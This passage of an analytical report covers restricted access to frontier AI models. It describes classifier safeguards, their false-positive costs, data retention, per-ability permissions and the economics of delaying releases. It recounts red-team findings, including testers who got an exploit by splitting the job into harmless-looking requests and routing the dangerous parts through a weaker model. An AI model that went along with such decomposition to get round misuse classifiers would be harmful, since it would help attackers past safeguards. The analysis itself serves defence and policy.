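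| Delayed weight release | Everything before publication, nothing afterwards | Everything before publication, nothing afterwards | The entire model | Time |

API-only deployment without vetting suits dangers that build up from many small acts, such as spam and fraud, because the developer can notice the pattern and close accounts before most of the damage occurs. This form of access offers much less protection when one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

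Vetting helps when the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it. A company testing its own defences and a gang attacking that company both want a working exploit, and their prompts may be identical. The developer can tell them apart only if it knows something about the customer. But customers who are not approved lose the whole model, including its help with harmless work. Between April and June 2026, customers outside Anthropic's programme could not use Mythos Preview even to write ordinary code.

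A product limited to one task suits cases where that task is mostly useful to defenders but free use of the model would be dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, which a person then reviews. It ran on Mythos 5.1 in September and now runs on Mythos 5.2. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it, although they need separate approval to use Mythos itself. Such a product partly answers the complaint that restriction shuts out ordinary defenders. Some risk remains, because an attacker with an Enterprise account could submit open-source code that other people run and use the scan to find its vulnerabilities.

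Selling a weaker model is simpler, but weaker models also improve. Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in the Firefox test. In a later version of the test with 250 attempts, Anthropic counted 131 working exploits for Opus 5 and 245 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 therefore needs its own safeguards, and a developer that relies on selling a weaker model has to test each new release.

Delaying a weight release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, helps only if the danger falls in the meantime. A delay gives maintainers time to repair software flaws, but it doesn't help against biological weapons, because no software update protects people from a new pathogen. Honest users have to wait, but they then gain more than other forms of access offer. They can adapt the model and keep sensitive data on their own machines, and nobody can take the model away. Shevlane points out that hosted access can provide some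 of these benefits. A developer can let customers make approved modifications, or let researchers test the model's internals, without handing over the weights.

### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Selling one model with two levels of safeguards suits cases where the dangers are confined to subjects that software can recognise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement for the current pair, released in November.

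In Fable 5.1, Anthropic screens for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block them. At Fable 5's launch in June, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models.

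What happens to a blocked request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to an Opus model and the user receives a notice. By default, the API returns a refusal with a reason. API customers can program their software to try another model, or have Anthropic's server switch automatically.

Anthropic initially made an exception for some requests about building frontier models, announcing that Fable would give weaker help with these without telling the user. It reversed the decision within 48 hours after an angry reaction, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An honest customer who sees a block can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who runs into a hidden limit gets a worse answer and has no reason to distrust it.

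Cybersecurity is difficult to screen because so much of it is dual use, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. In July Anthropic set out four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocks them |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Blocks them until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
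| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allows many but blocks a large share |
| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, investigating an attack | Allows them, apart from mistakes |

In September Anthropic began letting any customer use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model still refuses to look for them in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

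### What safeguards cost honest users

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Widening the margin catches more attackers, but when attackers are rare, most of the people it blocks are honest. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 100,000 cyber requests are malicious and that a developer can choose between two settings.

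| Setting | Malicious requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin: catches 90% of malicious requests, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Wide margin: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 99 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 |

The wide margin stops nine more malicious requests but blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, or 444 for each malicious request it stops. That tradeoff is worthwhile if one exploit could shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help from a model already on sale.

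Anthropic has not published the figures needed to do this calculation for Fable. It said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but this includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and the rate varied widely between users. Because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, a biologist would have triggered the safeguards constantly, while an accountant might never have seen them.

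According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the model refused none of a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34% in the Claude app, compared with 0.01% and 0.59% for Fable 5. But Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers, so these rates leave out the harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly block for customers. The card reports that Fable 5.1 makes far fewer of these wrongful blocks than Fable 5 did at launch, but still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5. It shows these block rates in charts without printing the numbers.

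Anthropic has made the classifiers stricter in some cases and more permissive in others. The one it added after the June suspension flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, a rewritten biology classifier cut the number of biology requests that Fable passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. The size of the reduction suggests that most of the earlier biology blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic had accepted them because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Fable still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not rely on it.

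The loss of performance is just as uneven. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific work, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On cyber tasks, the classifiers intervene so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8, an older model that is much weaker at writing exploits. Most customers therefore lose very little, but security researchers without special access lose nearly all of the newer model's advantage for offensive work.

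### Stored conversations and customer privacy

Outside testers have found Fable's safeguards hard to break. Before the June launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works on a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

In September the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the dangerous parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, so Fable may have added little. But a classifier that judges each request separately could miss a more serious project split up in the same way.

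Anthropic therefore wanted to look for patterns across many requests, which meant storing them. From 9 June it kept all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or answers. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data, to log whenever an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

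Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raised a further concern for business buyers, that safety monitoring had come uncomfortably close to possible government access. It thought so because the rule coincided with a White House order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to share frontier models with the government before release. As Forrester describes it, the scheme covers models and not customers' conversations, but a bank or law firm might still worry about where its data could end up.

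In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, law and other industries. Prompts and answers stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring runs on them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that future launches could follow this pattern, with developers having to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep the data on their own servers.

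While Anthropic prepared the new system, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. It no longer kept the records it had insisted on in June for those customers, although the classifiers could still check requests as they arrived. Customer-held storage addresses the privacy problem, but a dishonest customer might be able to delete or withhold evidence, so it is safest with companies the developer already knows.

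### Checking permission for a single ability

A developer does not have to decide on access to a whole model at once. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, proposed limiting models with dangerous abilities to vetted groups of users and approved uses, and restricting users who often trigger the safety monitors. A developer could apply the same idea to single abilities, keeping the model widely available and checking permission only when someone calls on a dual-use ability. Such a check could work as follows:

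1. A classifier, or a probe of the model's internal activity, recognises that a request needs a restricted ability, such as writing an exploit.
2. The server looks up whether the account has permission to use that ability for that purpose.
3. If it does, the model answers. If not, the server blocks the request or passes it to a weaker model.
4. The server records the attempt, and the developer can restrict an account that often triggers the monitors.

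Nobody would need vetting to use the model for tax returns or translation. In an early example of this approach, described by Shevlane, Google let only some customers use its image-recognition service to identify the faces of certain celebrities.

Anthropic has moved toward separate permissions for biology and cybersecurity. In June it planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. It now also lets vetted security teams use advanced cyber abilities on its Opus and Sonnet models. Separate permissions limit the damage from a mistake in vetting or a stolen password. A thief who takes over a security tester's account might be able to write exploits, but would get no extra help with virology.

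Permissions also reduce the number of harmless requests that a wide safety margin blocks. In the invented example, the wide setting blocked 4,995 harmless requests. If 4,000 of those came from security professionals with permission, only 995 would remain blocked, and the developer would not have to relax the classifier for anyone else.

The weak point of permission checks is recognising when a request uses the restricted ability. If an attacker divides an exploit into harmless-looking programming tasks, as the Trajectory Labs testers did, the server may never check for permission. Shah and colleagues recommend giving test teams advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because attackers may put in much more effort than testers. They also call for strong protection of the weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the server that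 checks permission.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where a user wants to cause harm, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Checking customers helps mainly with misuse. A misaligned model could cause harm while working for an honest, approved customer on a subject no classifier covers. Shah and colleagues propose addressing misalignment by training the model to behave as intended, monitoring what it does, and limiting which systems and data it can reach.

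## How a training investment is earned back

Every form of restricted access means turning away some paying customers or selling them a less useful product. The cost to a developer depends on how it normally earns back the money it spends on models. OpenAI alone spent about $15 billion on its models in 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026).

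### What a developer has to recover

The final training run, which produces the weights that customers use, is only part of the cost. Before it, the developer runs many smaller experiments to choose the model's design and data, and some of them fail. It also pays researchers and builds on methods it developed for earlier models. Sevilla and colleagues estimate OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025 as follows:

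| Item | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $8.3 billion |
| Staff, including pay in shares | $4.6 billion |
| Data, including payments to human experts | $1 billion |
| Other computing costs, such as networking | $0.6 billion |
| Offices and administration | $0.4 billion |

Once the model exists, these costs are sunk, meaning that no later decision can undo the spending. Suppose a model cost $5 billion to develop and would bring in $2 billion after the cost of serving customers. The developer ends up $3 billion short if it releases the model and $5 billion short if it doesn't. Release is worth $2 billion to the developer, and would be worth the same if the model had cost $1 billion or $20 billion. The decision to release should therefore depend on future earnings and harm, not on what the developer has already spent.

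Development costs matter much more for the next model, because the developer has not yet spent that money. A company that expects to earn $2 billion from a $5 billion project should not start it, unless the project has other benefits. It should expect to earn less if it thinks it will have to withhold the model. Investors make the same calculation when deciding whether to fund more training.

The calculation starts with gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers. Most of that cost is inference, the computing needed to run a trained model and answer requests. The other figure needed is model tenure, the time a model earns as a leading product before a rival or successor displaces it. The basic sum is:

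net return = (gross profit per month × tenure in months) − development cost

A model that costs $6 billion and earns a gross profit of $1 billion a month breaks even after six months. If a rival displaces it after four, the developer is $2 billion short.

### The argument that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, have both suggested that their models are profitable even though their companies lose money. In this argument, each model earns more than it cost to develop, but the company spends that surplus and more on a bigger successor. The following invented example assumes that each model earns twice its cost in the year after its development, and that the cost triples with each new model through the third.

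| Year | Gross profit from the current model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $9 billion | +$9 billion |

Every model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company loses money for three years. It makes a large profit in the fourth year because it has stopped increasing its spending.

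A company with unprofitable models can report similar losses. If each model in the example earned back only half its cost, the company would lose $1 billion, $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion in the first three years, and it would still lose money in the fourth. An investor cannot tell from annual results alone whether the models earn back their cost. Altman and Amodei also have an interest in the favourable answer, since they raise money from investors. Checking their argument requires comparing a particular model's earnings with its costs.

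### Epoch's study of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 in January 2026 and revised their estimates in March. They had cost and revenue figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes ChatGPT, the API and older models such as GPT-4o.

1. **Revenue.** OpenAI first earned over $1 billion in a month in July, and was earning about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. An average of nearly $1.5 billion over four months gives about $6 billion.
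2. **Inference.** Press reports implied that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, when its revenue was $13.1 billion. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that inference costs rose and fell with revenue, which gives about $4 billion for GPT-5's tenure. This includes free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of the cost.
3. **Development.** They counted what OpenAI spent between the release of its o3 model in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August. Because spending was growing quickly, they assigned about 35% of the year's $15 billion to this period, or about $5 billion.

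GPT-5 therefore made about $2 billion in gross profit over its four months, or $0.5 billion a month, which was about $3 billion less than it cost to develop. At that rate, recovering the development cost would have taken ten months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three.

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the calculation with a range of plausible inputs and estimated a gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of between 25% and 45%. Recovering GPT-5's cost would still have taken more than seven months at 45%, and about 13 months at 25%. An error in the margin is therefore unlikely to change the conclusion.

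Gross profit also overstates how much OpenAI had left to cover research. The company spent roughly another $1.7 billion on the staff who ran its products, on marketing and on administration, which left it close to breaking even before research costs. It also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion for the period. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out because it reflects how the two companies divide their earnings, not what it costs to run a model.

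### Which costs and earnings belong to one model

The weakest part of the study is its choice to count four months of research, which Sevilla and colleagues call illustrative. Earlier models such as o1 probably contributed to GPT-5's reasoning, so a fuller count might include some of their cost. But some of the work done between April and August will help later models, so part of its cost should be assigned to them. GPT-5 would have broken even during its tenure only if about 60% of the $5 billion were assigned to other models.

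Sevilla and colleagues also checked whether they had stopped counting GPT-5's earnings too early, since its replacement, GPT-5.2, might be a version of the same model. Including GPT-5.2's first three months raises gross profit to about $4 billion. But they assume that GPT-5.2 took at least two more months of research, which raises the development cost to over $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might close the gap, but at the $700 million a month in gross profit that OpenAI was earning by February, it would take more than four months.

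Earnings are just as hard to assign to a particular model. The study credits GPT-5 with all of OpenAI's gross profit, although many customers would have kept paying for GPT-4o and o3 if GPT-5 had never appeared. The extra gross profit from GPT-5, beyond what OpenAI would have earned from its older models, must have been smaller, at least at first. Over a longer period it might be most of the total, because customers would leave a company that stopped improving its models, though outsiders cannot tell how quickly. A developer that withholds a model gives up this extra gross profit, so the same uncertainty affects any estimate of what a restriction costs.

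The study found that GPT-5 probably did not pay for itself while it was OpenAI's leading model, but developing it may still have been worthwhile. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and investors, and that OpenAI's revenue was tripling each year. They thought it very possible that AI companies would become profitable.

### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

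The evidence improved in October 2026, when Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Epoch's figures for OpenAI came largely from press reports, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and an amendment a week later contained the company's own accounts.

Anthropic's finances in 2025 had been as weak as OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that it earned $4.5 billion that year but spent $6.8 billion on computing ($4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference) and $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff.

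The 2026 figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the investment research company Sacra. Some were calculated by subtraction or from a published ratio.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue left after computing | Operating profit or loss |
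|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.1 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The computing column includes research and training as well as inference. Anthropic's revenue therefore now covers all its computing, including work on models it has not yet released. In the second quarter, revenue also covered its other operating costs and left an operating profit.

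Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing ordered years ahead, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, in line with the profit of over $1 billion that *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had forecast in July.

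Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but Sacra's breakdown shows that $21.9 billion of it came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, instead attributed the loss largely to computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the first half's $80 billion loss also arose because Anthropic's rising share value made the notes more expensive on paper. Neither loss is much evidence of whether Anthropic's models earn back their costs.

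### Applying the GPT-5 test to Anthropic

Epoch's method compares gross profit in one period with development spending in an earlier period of the same length. For Anthropic, this means comparing third-quarter gross profit with second-quarter development costs. The result depends on the share of computing that serves customers, which was about 40% in 2025 but may have risen as sales grew. The next table shows the result for three different shares. To be strict, it counts all of Anthropic's second-quarter spending except inference as development costs, including marketing.

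| Share of computing that serves customers | Third-quarter gross profit | Second-quarter spending apart from inference | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $13.0 billion | $8.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 70% | $10.1 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 100% | $7.1 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.1 billion |

Anthropic passes in every case, even the impossible one where research uses no computing. The table's gross profit leaves out one direct cost, the share of revenue that Anthropic pays to cloud companies that resell its models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Counting these payments as a cost of serving customers would reduce both columns, so the surplus would shrink only by the amount the payments grew between the two quarters.

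The same accounts narrow the range of plausible margins. Before the filing, PitchBook, which supplies data to investors, estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. But all of Anthropic's computing that quarter, including inference, came to 48% of revenue, so its margin after inference must have been at least 52%. In the third quarter, computing took a larger share of revenue, and the minimum was 42%.

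Margins also differ between products. Analysts at the research company SemiAnalysis put the margin on API sales above 85% in July, as 许 reported in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. They thought subscriptions were far less profitable, because a customer paying $200 a month could use the models as much as an API customer paying $8,000 to $12,000. The developer would lose money if the average subscriber used as little as 5% to 10% of that allowance.

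The improvement since GPT-5 came about because monthly gross profit rose much faster than development costs. OpenAI's gross profit was about $0.5 billion a month during GPT-5's tenure, while Anthropic's was at least $2.4 billion a month in the third quarter, and about $4.3 billion if 40% of its computing served customers. Longer tenures do not explain the improvement, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 by September and Fable 5.2 in November, so each had less time as the leading version than GPT-5 did.

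### What a frontier model costs now

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year.

These totals cover many projects, and developers rarely say what a single model cost. Epoch's four-month method gives a rough current estimate. If Anthropic still devotes 60% of its computing to research, as it did in 2025, four months of research computing at the third-quarter rate cost about $8 billion, before staff and data. If OpenAI's research and development spending grew 2.3 times in 2026, the rate Sevilla and colleagues assumed for 2025, it would reach about $34 billion, or over $11 billion for an average four months. By this method, a frontier model in late 2026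 costs roughly $8 billion to $12 billion, compared with $5 billion for GPT-5.

At a gross profit of $4.3 billion a month, Anthropic would recover the training investment in two to three months. At OpenAI's late-2025 rate of $0.5 billion a month, recovering it would take between 16 months and two years.

### Whether the GPT-5 result still describes the industry

The result no longer describes Anthropic, but it may still describe OpenAI. OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it has reportedly postponed its own share sale until 2027. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August, or about $3.3 billion a month. At that level of sales, OpenAI would need a gross margin of about 86% to recover $11.4 billion in four months, and its margin in 2025 was around a third. Higher sales since August would lower the margin it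 needs, but OpenAI probably still takes more than four months to recover the cost of each model unless its margin has risen a great deal.

Smaller developers were much further from earning back their training investment when they last published detailed figures. In the first nine months of 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax had about $15 million left after paying for inference, and spent $142 million on computing for research. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had $18 million left after inference in the first half of 2025, and spent $183 million on research computing. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

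The difference is mostly one of scale. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, but each additional customer can add to gross profit. Altman and Amodei's argument is therefore right for a company with Anthropic's current sales, was probably wrong for OpenAI in 2025, and is wrong for a developer with few customers and a large training budget. It could also become wrong for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

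### Computing commitments

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing than it uses now. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. That total excludes a further estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

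About $448 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Its sales must grow considerably just to cover these payments. Most customers pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract, so they could leave while Anthropic still owed these payments.

Contracts like these resemble sunk costs, although Anthropic has not yet paid most of the money. It owes the money whether or not it releases a particular model, unless it can renegotiate the contracts or resell the computing. In principle, the commitments should not influence a release decision any more than past training costs should, but a company that is short of cash may feel it has to sell whatever models it has.

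Anthropic is far from that position. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz calculates that it still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised from investors. It could therefore afford to earn nothing from one model for several months, as long as customers kept buying its other models.

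## Calculating what a delay or restriction costs

Delaying or restricting a model costs a developer the gross profit the model would have earned, minus the profit the developer keeps because customers go on buying its older models. Suppose a company makes a gross profit of $2 billion a month from its existing models. A new model would make $1.2 billion a month, but $700 million of that would replace profit from customers who switch from the older models. The company's total would rise to $2.5 billion, so holding the new model back costs $500 million a month. An investor who counted the whole $1.2 billion would estimate the cost at more than twice that amount.

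For a simple delay, the calculation is:

cost of delay = (extra gross profit per month × months of tenure lost) + interest on the profit that arrives late

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model costs $3 billion to develop and adds $500 million a month in gross profit. It has eight months before a rival displaces it. If the company releases it at once, the model earns $4 billion, which is $1 billion more than it cost to develop.

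| What the company does | Gross profit earned | Surplus after development cost | Cost compared with immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at once | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | None |
| Delays two months; rival's date stays fixed | $3.0 billion | None | $1.0 billion |
| Delays two months; whole tenure moves back | $3.91 billion in today's money | $0.91 billion | $0.09 billion |
| Restricts sales for two months, earning 20% of full profit | $3.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
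| Delays two months when computing is sold out | $3.0 billion | None | $0.2 billion |
| Never releases | None | −$3.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

If the rival still arrives on the same date, a two-month delay leaves the company with six months of sales instead of eight. This cuts gross profit by a quarter and eliminates the entire surplus, because the development cost stays the same.

If the whole tenure moves back, the company still gets its eight months but receives the money later, so it loses only the return it could have earned on that money in the meantime. At a 15% yearly cost of capital, $4 billion received two months late is worth 4 / 1.15^(2/12), or $3.91 billion. The other rows exclude interest, which would add about $0.07 billion to the cost of the first delay.

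With restricted sales, the company earns $100 million a month for two months and $500 million a month for the remaining six. If it withholds the model permanently, it has no sales and never earns back the $3 billion it spent on development. That leaves it $4 billion worse off than releasing the model would have, since the development cost is spent either way.

A delay costs more when a model's tenure is short. If the model earned its $4 billion in four months instead of eight, a two-month delay would cost $2 billion, assuming the rival's release date stayed the same. Fable 5 and 5.1 were each Anthropic's leading model for only two or three months, so a two-month delay could take up most of one version's tenure.

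### Whether a delay shortens a model's tenure

In the example, a delay costs about ten times more when the rival's release date is fixed. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly. A rival has no reason to wait for a developer that is holding back a model. The developer's own next model may also arrive on its original schedule if its researchers keep working during the delay.

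A delay can slow down rivals that rely on distillation, because they need access to a model to copy it. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a two-month delay set such a rival back by one month, the model in the example would keep seven months of tenure, and the delay would cost about $0.5 billion before interest. The delay would not set back a rival that relies on its own research.

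The example also assumes that the model earns the same amount every month, but customers usually take time to adopt a new one. Suppose it adds $150 million in its first month and $100 million more in each month after that, which still comes to $4 billion over eight months. If adoption begins only on release, a two-month delay removes the last two months, which are the most profitable, and costs $1.6 billion. If the delay doesn't change how much customers are ready to buy on any given date, it removes the first two months and costs $0.4 billion. A developer can reduce the loss by letting some customers prepare their software for the model before general release.

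### When computing is sold out

A new model adds less profit when the company has no spare computers to run it on. Stratechery explains this as an opportunity cost, the value of what the company could have done with the same resources. AI chips cost about as much to own whether or not anyone uses them, so their owner keeps them busy and has to choose which customers to serve. Microsoft faced this choice when Azure, its cloud business, grew more slowly than investors expected. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said growth would have passed 40% if Microsoft had given Azure all the chips that came online over two quarters.

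In the invented example, suppose the company earns a gross profit of $500 million a month by running older models on a quarter of its computers. Running the new model on them would earn $600 million, so switching adds only $100 million a month. If the shortage lasts two months, an immediate release earns $3.2 billion over the model's tenure. A two-month delay earns $3 billion, so it costs the company $0.2 billion. The shortage costs another $0.8 billion whether or not the company delays the release.

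A restriction might cost the company nothing in those two months if a few approved customers paid enough to add the same $100 million a month as a general release, after subtracting lost sales of older models.

Companies can also buy more computing capacity to relieve a shortage. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, a developer whose data centres arrive late has to limit usage, turn new customers away temporarily, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing. If the company in the example paid an extra $300 million a month for rented capacity, it could serve the new model without taking computers from the older ones. The new model would then add $200 million a month instead of $100 million, and a two-month delay would cost $400 million.

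Spare computing capacity has the opposite effect. Suppose the $500 million of extra gross profit consists of $800 million in revenue minus $300 million in computing. If the company has already paid for the computers and has no other use for them, holding the model back saves none of the $300 million. A two-month delay then costs the full two months of revenue, or $1.6 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's fixed computing payments, which would therefore make it more expensive to withhold a model in a year when Anthropic had computers to spare.

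### Lost customers, slower learning and serious incidents

The example assumes that the older models sell just as well during the delay, but some customers may leave for a rival with a better model. If customers who bring in $50 million of gross profit a month leave for a year, the delay costs another $0.6 billion. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that revenue from usage can fall as fast as it rose.

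Stricter checks on customers can also reduce existing revenue. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic would have lost some of this money if it had identified those customers sooner.

A developer also learns from how customers use a model, including where it fails and which tasks they will pay for. If a delay makes the next model two weeks late, and that model would also have added $500 million a month, the company loses roughly another $250 million. A restricted release provides some of this information, but releasing a model only to security specialists won't show how it performs in accounting or customer service.

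The risk of a serious incident can make a delay profitable. Suppose criminals could use the model in an attack that would cost the developer $20 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. If a two-month delay lowers the chance of this by five percentage points, it saves $1 billion on average, as much as the delay costs when the rival's date is fixed. A less severe incident might only force the developer to take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for 19 days in June. At the example's rate, 19 days offline would cost about $0.3 billion.

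These sums include only the developer's own losses, so a delay that loses the company money can still benefit society. Restriction still leaves some risk of an incident. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating reports that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

### Anthropic's revenue while it withheld Mythos Preview

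Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and made Fable 5 generally available nine weeks later, as Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported on 9 June. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by more than half between April and May, although most customers could buy only its weaker models.

| Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Access to Mythos-class models |
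|---|---|---|
| February | About $14 billion | None |
| Early April | $30 billion | Approved partners from 7 April |
| May | $47 billion | Approved partners |
| July | $65 billion | Fable 5 on general sale |
| 30 September | About $71 billion | Fable 5.1 on general sale |
| 31 October | About $81 billion | Fable 5.1 on general sale |

The February figure comes from Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, the May figure from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the July figure from Blodget's *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (2026). Ehsan supplied the last two figures and calculated the September one himself.

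Anthropic now computes its run rate as 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees plus 12 times a month's subscription fees. One busy month can therefore raise the figure sharply. Ehsan notes that no outside party has verified it, and that it can include payments from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its rules.

Much of the spring's growth began before the restriction. According to *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), the $30 billion figure implied that revenue had risen 58% in March alone. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.7 to ordinary customers on 16 April, nine days after it announced the restriction, according to ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*. The restriction therefore cost Anthropic the extra gross profit that Mythos Preview would have added to what it earned from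 Opus 4.7.

The announcement may have helped to sell the older models. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was good brand-building and appealed to chief security officers. According to ABI Research, sceptics pointed to Anthropic's valuation, which had climbed from $380 billion in February to as much as $800 billion. But the company's revenue had roughly doubled in the same period, which would have raised its valuation even without publicity from Mythos.

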